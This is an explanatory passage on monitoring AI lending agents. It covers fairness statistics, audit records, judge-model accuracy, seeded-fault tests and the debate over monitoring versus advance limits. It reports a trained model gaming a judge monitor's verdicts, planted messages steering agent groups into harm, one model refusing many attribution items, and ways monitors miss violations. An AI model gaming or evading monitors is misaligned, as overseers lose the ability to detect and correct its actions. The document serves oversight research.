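For concentration of exposure, economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the percentage shares:

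$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

The index reaches 10,000 when one share is 100%. If 40% of the lender's money goes to workers at one factory and 10% goes to workers at each of six other employers, the index is 2,200. Dividing 10,000 by 2,200 gives about 4.5, so the lending is as concentrated as if it were split equally among the staff of four or five employers.

A running total for each person affected can reveal harm that builds up from small permitted actions. If an agent may raise a customer's credit limit by 500 without approval, and six agents each do so once in a year, the customer has 3,000 of extra credit that nobody reviewed. This is the easiest harm to detect, because a sum has no sampling error. The only requirement is that all the agents record the same customer number for that customer.

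To check whether agents move together, the lender can divide the variance of their combined result by the sum of their separate variances. If that ratio is $V$ for $n$ agents, their average correlation is roughly

$$r = \frac{V - 1}{n - 1}.$$

A ratio of 3 for the lender's 20 agents means a correlation of about 0.11. With 60 days of data, chance would typically shift the ratio by about a fifth. The lender first has to remove swings caused by the applicants, or a Monday with many weak applications will look like agents copying one another.

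A good result on one measure can hide a bad one on another. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) gave a small language model 32 real credit applications, with its settings fixed to make it as repeatable as possible. The model approved all 32, including 12 that an earlier credit model had denied. A chain that approves everyone has no gap in approval rates between groups, so the lender has to watch its overall approval rate and losses too.

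### The month's figures, pooled and agent by agent

Suppose the lender tightens its policy and then approves 42% of 9,000 applicants with long credit histories and 38% of 1,000 with thin files. The standard error, which is the amount by which chance typically shifts the gap, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{9000} + \frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{1000}} \approx 0.016.$$

The 4-point gap is therefore about 2.5 standard errors from zero. If the chain treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one month in 70.

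| Data | Long histories | Thin files | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, one month | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2.5 |
| All agents, one week | about 2,080 | about 230 | 3.4 points | 1.2 |
| One agent, one month | 450 | 50 | 7.2 points | 0.55 |

No single agent's monitor could show this gap. If all 20 agents tested their own data at the 5% level, between one and two would raise an alarm on average, compared with one if there were no gap. Pooling the agents' existing decisions does show the gap, provided somebody is allowed to read them all together. About 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 1,000 thin-file applicants, so adding more applicants with long histories would hardly reduce it.

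The pooled test can also miss a real gap. At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, it would detect a true gap of 4 points in about seven months out of ten.

Showing that a gap exists is also easier than showing that it breaks the limit. The month's data are compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 7 points, and the lender's limit is 2. If the true gap is 4 points, the lender needs about one month of data for an 80% chance of showing that it is above zero, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. For the same chance of showing that the gap is above 2 points, it needs about four months of data, and for above 3 points, about sixteen.

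*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) proves that a test the lender can check continuously also needs roughly four times as much data when the distance to the limit is halved. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found that, in audits on benchmark datasets, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict on models near the limit. Seeing a model's scores as well as its decisions made some audits much shorter but helped little near the limit. The lender therefore needs a rule for inconclusive months. For example, it could investigate whenever it can't rule out a gap above the limit, which would mean more investigations but fewer long waits.

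### Concentration in US mortgage lending

Han's loan-level analysis of US mortgages illustrates what live records can show. Lenders file public data on each mortgage application, including which automated underwriting system assessed it. Han collected 24.4 million credit decisions made by 4,487 lenders in six large states from 2019 to 2023. Automated systems had assessed about 16.6 million of these applications. Most of those went through one of two systems run by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

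| Year | Automated assessments | Fannie Mae's system | Freddie Mac's system | Both | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.9 million | 63.9% | 15.9% | 79.8% | 4,535 |
| 2020 | 4.8 million | 64.8% | 23.9% | 88.7% | 4,832 |
| 2021 | 5.1 million | 64.4% | 25.6% | 90.0% | 4,834 |
| 2022 | 2.1 million | 61.8% | 22.2% | 84.0% | 4,416 |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 55.8% | 21.9% | 77.7% | 3,786 |

In 2021 the market was about as concentrated as if two systems had shared it equally. Of the 2,376 lenders that used automated systems, 35.9% sent more than 99% of their automated decisions through a single system.

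These figures measure how much lenders depend on the same systems, and Han doesn't claim that they show harm. The filings don't record when a system changed version, so nobody can use them to check whether an update shifted decisions at thousands of lenders at once. The analysis concerns conventional underwriting systems, not AI agents, and it doesn't compare approval rates between groups. Somebody could add that comparison, since the filings record applicants' race and sex, but the public files leave out credit scores and later repayment, which makes any gap hard to interpret.

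### What defeats detection

The lender can count approvals on the same day but may not learn who repays for a year or more. Some measures need repayment data. Equal opportunity, for instance, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. In the audits by Pitsiorlas and colleagues, this measure needed far more data than a simple comparison of approval rates, partly because fewer people counted towards it.

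The lender can get a faster answer from an early sign, such as a missed payment in the first three months, but the sign may mean different things in the two groups. People new to credit might miss a first payment because they set up the transfer wrongly, and then repay in full. The lender therefore has to check the early sign against each group's final outcomes once they are known.

Logs should also record harm whenever it becomes known. *agent-risk* (2026) presents a method for estimating how a change to an agent affects the chance of harm. In one simulated test, the method could certify that the chance was at most 25.3% when the log recorded harm at every step, but only a looser limit of 35.3% without that record.

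However long the lender waits, it won't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can learn this by approving a few of them at random. About 620 thin-file applicants are refused each month in the example, so approving 5% of them would produce about 370 loans in a year. If 15% of these borrowers default and each default costs 3,000, the lender loses about 170,000 before interest and learns the group's default rate to within about 4 percentage points. It also needs a similar sample of refused applicants with long credit histories for comparison, and some borrowers in both samples will end up with debts they can't pay.

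Group labels can be missing too. The lender knows who has a thin file but may not know applicants' ethnicity. It could guess from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses make the gap look smaller. Suppose a group makes up 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and guessing correctly labels 80% of them but wrongly includes 5% of everybody else. Only 64% of the people labelled as members belong to the group. A true gap of 4 points then looks like about 2.5 points, which is 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2.5. This assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to the lender's decisions, which may be false if the guesses rely on addresses and the lender's policy favours some areas. Asking a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity avoids the guessing, but it costs money and some people won't answer.

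A change in who applies can widen the gap, just as it can lower the overall approval rate. To adjust for this, the lender can measure the gap within each income band and then average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of applicants before the change. The average stays fairly precise, but with ten equal bands, a month's estimate for any one band would typically be off by about 5 points. Chugg and colleagues use a related kind of weighting for records collected for another purpose, and their test takes longer the less those records resemble the whole population.

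Pooling can even reverse a result. The same overall rates of 42% and 38% could come from these two loan products:

| | Small loans | Large loans | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long histories | 48% of 7,000 | 21% of 2,000 | 42% of 9,000 |
| Thin files | 53% of 400 | 28% of 600 | 38% of 1,000 |

Applicants with thin files are approved more often than other applicants within each product, but less often overall, because most of them ask for large loans, which the lender approves less often. If applicants chose the product themselves, the comparison within products is probably the fairer one. If the intake agent steered people with thin files towards large loans, the steering is the fault, and splitting the data by product hides the harm that the overall gap measures. The approval figures are the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out how people came to apply for each product.

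The last obstacle is the false alarms that come from checking the gap every day. Chugg and colleagues apply the gambler's test, described earlier for policy violations, to group gaps. The gambler now bets on one applicant from each group at a time:

$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,\bigl[1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t^{\text{long}} - y_t^{\text{thin}})\bigr].$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake, which the gambler sets before seeing the decisions. As before, the money starts at 1 and the alarm sounds at 20. On credit-default and US census data, repeating an ordinary test on each new batch produced far too many false alarms, while the betting test kept them within its limit.

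The test is slow. Detecting a 4-point gap would take about 1,800 pairs on average, or nearly two months of thin-file applicants, even if the best stake were known in advance. Pairing also does not use most of the applicants with long histories. Betting on group averages from small batches recovers some of that loss.

### Whether the chain caused the gap and whether it is harmful

Even if the lender is sure of the 4-point gap, the people who made the decisions before the chain may have produced the same gap. Comparing the chain with the lender's old records is easy, but interest rates, advertising and applicants will have changed since then. The lender could instead have staff decide a sample of current applications without seeing the chain's answers. This takes staff time, and staff may be less careful with decisions that have no effect.

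Random assignment gives the clearest answer. The lender sends half of its applications to the chain and half to the former process, then subtracts one process's gap from the other's. With a month's data, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 points, twice as large as before. If the chain adds 4 points to the gap, the lender needs about five months for an 80% chance of detecting it. During that time, half the applicants go through whichever process is worse for them. A staged rollout, in which branches adopt the chain on different dates, is easier to run, but a local factory closure could look like an effect of the chain.

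To compare a system with an earlier version, the lender must also have kept that version. Han compared two versions of a simple credit model that were almost equally accurate but gave different decisions for 23 of 1,937 applicants, all close to a cut-off. If people with little credit history tend to score near a cut-off, an update could affect them more than others without changing the accuracy figures.

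Testing agents one at a time may not reveal which of them is responsible for a harm. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had teams of three language models discuss income predictions and credit risks, and measured how much more accurate the results were for one sex than the other. In one team, the models had gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points when they worked alone, but 13.3 or 13.6 as a team, depending on how they discussed the cases. Another team had a smaller gap than any of its members. On most measures the typical team was slightly fairer than its members, but in extreme cases the gap grew about tenfold.

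The tests used only 488 income records and 763 credit records, so some of these differences may be chance, and a gap that starts tiny can more easily grow tenfold. The results are still a good reason for the lender to test the whole chain with one part changed, as in the replays of old cases. One comparison in *agent-risk* suggests that replays can be accurate, since harm occurred in 555 of 1,200 replays and 554 of 1,200 live runs.

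Language models can sometimes trace a collective failure to particular messages. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) planted messages that together led a group of agents into harmful behaviour. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the planted messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in all 1,779 that it answered, but refused the other 741. This could help the lender if one agent's false note about fraud had spread to the others. It would help less with a gap across 10,000 separate applications, where there may be no small set of messages to find.

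Even a gap that the chain caused may not be harmful. To judge this, the lender needs to know how refused applicants with thin files would have repaid, which the random approvals measure. If thin-file applicants just below the pass mark default less often than approved applicants with long histories just above it, the lender is turning away good borrowers. If they default more often, the gap may reflect a real difference in risk. Some people would still object, because a person who can't get a first loan can't build a credit history. A gap that the chain inherited can also be harmful. Data can inform the judgement, but somebody at the lender has to make it and give reasons.

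### Evidence from agents in production

No published field study appears to have measured aggregate harm from a fleet of AI agents in production. The closest studies count individual faults. *Owner-Harm* (2026) describes a monitor called Nous that ran alongside an existing rule-based monitor in a live multi-agent system for more than 11 days. The two agreed on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had passed, mostly cases where an agent read something and then sent it to a recipient its owner didn't trust. The system's developer reviewed a sample of these calls already knowing Nous's verdicts, so the review wasn't independent. Each verdict covered a single call, so the results would not have shown harm made up of individually acceptable calls.

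*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a much larger study that collected more than 750,000 customised versions of ChatGPT over eight months and found thousands that broke the platform's rules. The study counted the rule-breakers but didn't measure the combined effect of the many versions that complied.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose field trials that would fill part of this gap. The trials would record how often a collective limit is broken, for how long and by how much, and compare that with the customer delays, needless restrictions and lost business that containment causes. The researchers note that a bank testing its own controls has an incentive to find that the controls work, so they want the bank to register its hypotheses in advance, let outside academics publish whatever they find, and give regulators the raw records.

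## Whether monitors see enough and can be trusted

Every check on the lender's chain relies on a complete record of its actions and an accurate reading of that record. If either is missing, the lender may not find out, because an unlogged action looks the same as one that never happened, and a judge model that misses violations gives the same clean report as it would if there were none.

### What the record has to hold

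Suppose an applicant asks in November why the lender refused her in March. To answer her properly, the lender needs eight kinds of information.

| Part of the record | Entry for this refusal | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Decision agent 7, application 4417 | Lender |
| Delegation path | Manager, orchestrator, agent 7, and the limits at each step | Lender |
| Versions | Model, prompt and tools in use that day | Model supplier, lender, bureau |
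| Inputs | Application form and three payslips | Lender |
| Tool results | The bureau's reply and when it arrived | Bureau, lender |
| Policy applied | Lending policy, version 12 | Lender |
| Action | The refusal and the letter | Lender |
| Later outcome | Whether she borrowed elsewhere and repaid | Other lenders, perhaps the bureau |

No single company can complete this table. The model supplier knows which version of its model answered but may not know that the answer decided a loan. The bureau knows how it calculated the score but not what the lender did with it. Rao and colleagues describe the same problem for AI systems in general, where a developer learns how customers use its model only if the customers monitor that use and share what they find. Companies may also withhold information to protect trade secrets or avoid legal trouble.

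The lender therefore needs one case number that stays with the application at every company involved, like the task number in Hong's system. The software around the intake agent generates this number at random and attaches it to every message and tool call. Each step also gets its own number and records the number of the step that caused it, so a reviewer can rebuild the sequence even if two companies' clocks differ. The bureau returns the case number with its reply and keeps it in its own log. If the bureau's systems can't store the case number, the lender can record the bureau's reference next to it.

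*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) puts such identifiers inside the messages between agents and tools. A control has to copy the identifier from the message it checked, so an invented log entry can be detected. This is harder across companies because agent identifiers aren't yet standardised.

The lender can't use a shared number to find an action that nobody logged, but it can look for gaps by comparing its log with records that others keep. If the bureau bills it for 10,140 searches and the log shows 10,020, 120 are missing from the log. Adding another control may not close every gap. Toyoda and colleagues found no place to put a control that would check every kind of action they studied, although they tested only some kinds and assessed the rest by analysis.

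### What 278 flags are worth

Now suppose the record is complete and a judge model reads all 10,000 of the month's traces, of which 1% break the policy. The judge flags 80% of the violations (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of the clean traces (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean traces | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All traces | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

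The judge is right about 97.8% of the traces, but only 80 of its 278 flags (29%) are correct. A manager who counted every flag as a violation would estimate the violation rate at 2.8%, almost three times the true rate.

If the lender knows the judge's accuracy, it can correct the total. Let $p$ be the flag rate, $\theta$ the true violation rate, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. Flags come from violations the judge catches and clean traces it gets wrong, so

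$$p = s_e\,\theta + (1-s_p)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + s_p - 1}{s_e + s_p - 1} = \frac{0.0278 + 0.98 - 1}{0.80 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0078}{0.78} = 1\%.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. The lender can use the estimator to estimate the number of violations, but not to identify which flags are right.

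### When the judge's accuracy changes

The correction uses accuracy figures from an earlier test. If the judge has changed since then, the result can be badly wrong, even when the true violation rate is still 1%.

| Judge's accuracy now | Flags | "Corrected" rate from the old figures |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 278 | 1.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 258 | 0.7% |
| Specificity falls to 97% | 377 | 2.3% |
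| Specificity rises to 99% | 179 | −0.3% |

A one-point fall in specificity distorts the estimate more than a 20-point fall in sensitivity, because clean traces outnumber violations by 99 to 1. The last row shows a negative violation rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that the formula gives a negative answer whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. The lender can at least tell that a negative result is wrong, but could mistake 2.3% for a real rise in violations.

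The error also grows as the judge gets worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the error is inversely proportional to Youden's J, the formula's denominator. A one-point mistake about the false-alarm rate shifts the answer by about 1.3 points when J is 0.78 and by about 5 points when J is 0.2.

A judge's accuracy can change with the model it is judging, even if the judge stays the same. When Fiedler used one judge model to mark biology exam answers, its J was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Exam answers are much simpler than agent traces, but the same thing could happen at the lender. If the supplier updates the decision agents' model, the lender has to measure the judge's accuracy again.

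### How judges compare with human reviewers

A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% would be good by the standards of recent tests on agents. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human labels on 207 cases from a simulated flight-booking agent. The judge flagged 77% of the cases, while the human annotators flagged 20%. It missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, which works out to a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 27%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.08. The two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, disagreed with each other on only one case, so the rules were probably clear enough.

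The judge also gave the same answer more than 90% of the time when rerun on the same question, so the lender can't establish a judge's accuracy by repeating a question.

Other judges miss too many violations. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) tested a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) on 30 runs from the ClawsBench benchmark. The committee agreed with the human verdict on 24 runs but found only one of the five violations, and its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. With so few violations, the true detection rate is very uncertain.

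Judges do better on narrow questions. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge looking for leaks of protected data agreed with people on 92% of 50 tasks (kappa 0.83). The judge had clear rules about what the agent could share and had to point to the leaked text. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with three annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. Agreement was strong on specific checks, such as which files an agent had read, but weak on whether the agent had followed its instructions across a long log. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that AgentRewardBench (2025), an earlier benchmark of judges on web agents, found that no judge was best everywhere.

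Zhang and colleagues used conversations generated by test software to study an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 conversations, human review found 23 defects and the automatic gate flagged nothing. Correcting the gate's flag rate cannot recover the true defect rate here, because a flag rate of zero always gives a corrected rate of zero or less.

The judge had flagged much more than the gate reported. In 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. Its scoring form had no category for such faults, so it filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or did not pass a fixed test. A better judge model would not have fixed this. The lender should make sure that its judge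 has somewhere to record each kind of violation, and that serious ones reach somebody who can act.

### Cost, privacy and reviewers' time

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which screen a model's output for policy violations, now add about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23%. The article's statement that they can add over 20% is therefore out of date. The newer design runs a light check on everything and reserves the expensive analysis for the small share that looks risky.

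The lender could use the same arrangement, but the 1% may not apply, because reading a whole trace takes more computing than screening one output. The second-stage judge also can't catch violations that the first-stage check doesn't forward. If a light check forwards 95% of violations and the judge catches 80% of those, the two together catch 76%.

Reviewers' time is likely to be the larger cost. At ten minutes each, 278 flags take about 46 hours a month to review. A judge as inaccurate as the one in the flight-booking test would raise about 7,350 flags, which would take more than 1,200 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day. That figure doesn't measure the strain of reviewing agents, but many security alerts are also false positives. A loan reviewer also needs specialist knowledge to tell a defensible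 refusal from a discriminatory one.

Judge models can still save a lot of labour. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that has measured harmful content daily for over a year. By the company's own figures, it costs about 95% less per label than human review. However, judging an image or a short post is easier than judging an agent's trace.

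Privacy limits what monitors can read. A lending trace contains payslips and credit files, and Rao and colleagues cite legal barriers to sharing such logs without consent. Using a random case number doesn't make them anonymous, because timestamps and other details can still identify a person. The lender can limit each monitor to the data its rule requires. Checking the age of a bureau record requires only two timestamps, but checking the reason in a refusal letter requires most of the file. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared trace format that specifies from the start what companies log, who may read it and how long they keep it. If the lender deletes its traces after six months, it can't connect them with loans that default after a year.

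### Checking the monitor

The lender can test its judge with seeded cases, which are traces containing a deliberately planted fault. It might take the traces of 100 past refusals, remove the step that verified income from each, and mix them with ordinary traces. If the judge flags 80 of the 100, its sensitivity for that fault is probably between 71% and 87%. Someone who doesn't run the judge should plant the faults. Seeded cases cover only faults that somebody thought of, and planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

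The test should continue until an alarm reaches the person responsible, because the coffee brand's judge wrote notes that had no effect. Toyoda and colleagues apply a similar test to controls that block actions. Their software attempts one forbidden action before each measurement and continues only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. The lender could do this every morning with a dummy loan above the agent's limit.

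The lender can rescore old letters to see whether its judge has changed. If people also label those letters and a fixed sample of traces, the lender can rerun the judge on them after each update to the judge's model or prompt to see whether it has become more or less accurate. Dobi and colleagues do this with examples that policy specialists labelled, and they record the model, prompt and policy versions for every run. If the measured rate jumps, they have the same items labelled again before they accept the change as real.

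The human labels need checking too. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the coffee conversations, one found 15 defects, and the other found 8 of those plus 1 that the first had missed.

The lender also needs to review fresh traces, because a fixed sample can't show whether new ones have become harder to judge. Suppose reviewers read all 278 flagged traces and a random 1,000 of the 9,722 that passed. They confirm 80 violations among the flagged traces and would expect to find about two in the sample of 1,000, which implies about 20 among all the traces that passed. The estimated total is then 100 violations, with a typical sampling error of about 14. Reading 1,278 random traces without using the judge would give a typical error of about 28. Reviewing fresh traces is safer than using the correction formula because it doesn't assume that the judge is as accurate as it was last month.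 The review takes about 213 hours at ten minutes a trace. A smaller sample would take less time but give a rougher estimate.

Dobi and colleagues sample risky items more often, then weight the results to correct for this. At Pinterest, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample for the same number of labels.

The last remedy is to add a second monitor. Suppose both monitors had the accuracy in the worked example and made independent mistakes. If a flag from either monitor were enough, they would catch 96 of the 100 violations, with about 392 false alarms. If both had to flag a trace, they would catch 64, with about 4 false alarms. But language models make many of the same mistakes, so the second monitor should work differently, for example by applying a coded rule to the log.

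In the flight-booking study, Mishra and colleagues trained a model to provoke violations and used the judge's verdicts as part of its reward. During one training run, the number of times the judge reported that the agent had made a change without the customer's confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A coded rule that checked the log confirmed none of these reports, which exposed a serious fault. The model had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge mistook for violations. If the lender adjusts its agents' prompts until the judge stops reporting violations, it could cause the opposite problem, because violations might continue in a form the judge doesn't recognise.

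Two different monitors may often disagree. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a formal check with a judge model on whether the tool results supported the agent's answer in 1,917 traces. The two agreed 77.6% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. The formal check accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, which implies that only about 2.5% passed both. The comparison can't show which monitor was right, so the lender should send a sample of the disagreements to human reviewers. It should also send them a few traces that both monitors passed, because any violations that both missed will be among those.

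## Whether monitoring can replace limits set beforehand

Even an error-free monitor usually detects an action only after it has happened. The lender can reopen a wrongful refusal, but money paid into a stranger's account may be unrecoverable. Nagaraj and Lee, who don't speak for the Federal Reserve, argue that monitoring can't replace limits set beforehand when harm is irreversible. Such a limit might give an agent no way to pay a stranger. The counterargument is that nobody can foresee every failure, and that quick containment keeps most unforeseen ones small.

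### Probability, severity and reach

Nagaraj and Lee start from the formula that banks use for expected loan losses, which multiplies the chance of default by the share of the debt lost and the amount owed. Their version for agents is

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability of a harmful action} \times \text{severity} \times \text{reach}.$$

The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. If each of $T$ steps is independently harmful with probability $h$, the chance of at least one harmful action is $1-(1-h)^T$. Severity is the damage left after any recovery, which requires someone to detect the action in time and undo it. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems that one action can affect.

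Suppose the lender adds a payments agent that releases 20 loans of 9,000 at a time. Each release takes ten steps, and each step has a 0.1% chance of sending the batch to the wrong accounts, so about 1% of batches go astray. If the lender detects 80% of wrong payments in time and recovers 90% of those, it loses 28% of the misdirected money, or 50,400 of the 180,000 in a batch. The expected harm is then about 500 a batch. If the money can't be recovered, detection doesn't reduce the loss, and the expected harm rises to about 1,800. In either case, a rule that the agent can pay only the account named on the loan application would prevent most of the harm.

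The three factors also tend to get worse together. An attacker who makes a harmful action more likely may also hide it from the monitors and open more accounts to the agent. In a simulation of customer-service agents, Nagaraj and Lee multiplied the averages of the three factors and got an expected loss of $838 a session, while the true average was $1,775. A lender that measures each factor separately could underestimate its losses in the same way. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee did not calibrate them to a real deployment or market, and they call calibration the central open problem.

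### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute shared harm

A fault in a model that every agent uses does not average out across a large fleet the way independent mistakes do. Suppose independent mistakes cost the lender 10 per agent in an average month, and each month there is also a 0.5% chance of a bad update to the shared model, which would cost 1,000 per agent. The expected monthly cost is 15 per agent.

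That average hides the bad months, so Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, which here is the average cost in the worst 1% of months. For a very large fleet it approaches

$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau} + \mu = \frac{1000 \times 0.005}{0.01} + 10 = 510,$$

where $M$ is the cost of the shared fault, $p$ its probability, $\mu$ the average cost of independent mistakes, and $1-\tau$ the share of months that count as the worst. Half of those months contain the bad update, which affects every agent at once. Adding more agents leaves the figure at 510. If each agent had its own model and the updates failed independently, it would fall towards 15.

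Extra monitors have a similar limit. A fifth monitor that reads the same log as the other four adds almost nothing, because if the log is falsified, all five will be wrong. Adding monitors also doesn't help detect something that none of them measures. If they all only count the lender's payments, they won't detect the agent sending the usual number of payments to the wrong people.

### Events that a monitor cannot intercept

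Nagaraj and Lee treat irreversible events as random arrivals at a rate $\Lambda$. The chance of at least one during a period $T$ is

$$1 - e^{-\Lambda T}.$$

At a rate of one event per 100 months, the chance of an event within a year is 11.3%. The formula doesn't include the monitors, so adding more of them, running them more often or giving them more power doesn't change that chance. A limit set beforehand does change $\Lambda$. If it halves the rate by removing some of the ways an agent can send an irrecoverable payment, the chance within a year falls to 5.8%.

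This result follows almost directly from its assumptions. The irreversible event takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it. Its rate depends only on the actions available to the agent, and nothing the monitoring system does while the chain is running can change it. Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation in which the chance of the event stayed the same whatever the monitors did, but the simulation drew the event times independently of the monitors, so this outcome was almost certain.

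The assumption about the rate is the weakest one for a lender. An agent may show signs of trouble before it does something irreversible, such as sending a payment. For example, it might look up an account unrelated to the application, or write in its reasoning text what it is about to do. If software suspends the agent at that point, its rate of irreversible events falls to zero while the rest of the chain keeps running.

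Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and that in their model the controller learns of the event only when it happens. This is right for events that come without warning, but the paper has no data on how many do.

The formula also counts only whether an event happens, not how many times. If a fault sends one wrong payment every ten minutes, a monitor that raises the alarm after the first payment can't save that money. But if the lender stops the agent within half an hour, it loses about three payments instead of the 144 it would lose over a full day. Monitoring can greatly reduce irreversible harm that builds up through many small losses, even when it can't prevent the first one.

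### When a check counts as prevention

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a reviewer who can block the irreversible action could partly replace prevention, and they say their result is "not a universal law". In their example, irreversible losses in the worst 1% of sessions averaged about $148,000, compared with a limit of $2,500. These losses were rare enough to fall entirely within that 1%, so blocking a given share of them at random would cut the average by the same share. A reviewer who blocked 95% would leave an average of about $7,400, and meeting the limit would require blocking more than 98%.

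They also count a confirmation step or a mandatory delay before settlement as prevention, because either one changes what the agent can do. Suppose the lender holds every payment for four hours. A monitor finds a wrong payment after three hours, and a manager cancels it half an hour later. The hold gave them time to stop the payment, but it would only have postponed the loss if the monitor had not found the error.

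Nagaraj and Lee would credit the hold, while an engineer who builds monitors would credit the monitor. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether a control counts as prevention or monitoring. The authority checks that run before every tool call count as prevention here, even though they operate on a live chain and many engineers would call them runtime monitoring.

### The case for graduated containment

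Srikumar and Nguyen object that relying on limits alone assumes somebody can predict the failure, whereas monitoring is meant to catch failures nobody predicted. The lender can bar payments to unknown accounts, but it couldn't have written a rule against the bureau's zeros before anyone thought of them. Limits also stop agents from doing some useful work. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the share of agents' tools that edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. This gives agents more ways to do lasting damage, but companies would also give up more by withholding those tools.

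De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues predict that a system which monitors the whole population of agents and can restrict them will make collective violations rarer, shorter and less severe than controls on individual agents would. Field data could refute this containment hypothesis, which depends on the three conditions described earlier: measurable harm, software that can restrict every important action, and a response fast enough to prevent serious harm. The thin-file simulation fits the prediction, but its software had immediate access to the exact approval gap.

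Containment proceeds in steps, so a weak alarm need not stop the whole chain. At the lender, the steps after an alarm about thin-file refusals might look like this:

| Step | What the lender does | What happens to applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Tests the approval gap daily and reviews more refusals | Wrongful refusals continue |
| Reduced authority | Lets agents approve thin-file applications but sends proposed refusals to staff | Reviewers can correct a refusal before the letter goes out |
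| Sandboxing | Runs the agents on copies while staff make the decisions | The agents' mistakes no longer reach anyone |
| Shutdown | Switches the agents off | Staff handle everything, so decisions take longer |

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues allow violations or drift to trigger an immediate cut in an agent's authority, but they require a person to approve any increase. They also say that good scores on other risks should never offset the risk from an agent's access to payments or its right to take irreversible actions. On irreversible harm, they are closer to Nagaraj and Lee than the dispute over monitoring suggests. Nagaraj and Lee accept that monitoring can be decisive when harm is reversible.

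### A budget for delay

For a fault that does harm at a steady rate, the basic calculation is

$$\text{harm before containment} = \text{rate of harm} \times (\text{detection delay} + \text{response time}).$$

Suppose the bureau's zeros cause ten wrongful refusals a day. The lender can test the bureau's replies more often, or it can have software cut the agents' authority within an hour instead of waiting up to two days for a manager to respond.

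| Test | Average detection delay | Response time | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 2 days | 55 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 2 days | 25 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 2 days | 20 |
| Daily | 12 hours | 1 hour | 5 |
| Hourly | 30 minutes | 1 hour | Fewer than 1 |

Once the lender tests daily, responding faster helps much more than testing more often. Hourly tests prevent only five more refusals if the alarm sits in a manager's inbox for two days.

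False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. If one test in 200 gives a false alarm, as assumed earlier, and each alarm suspends the chain for half a day, hourly testing would delay about 7,200 applications a year. The lender could avoid most of these delays by repeating a failed test before suspending the chain. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in four and a half years of hourly testing. But a ten-minute network fault could easily cause both, so the lender should wait a little before repeating the test, or repeat it over another connection.

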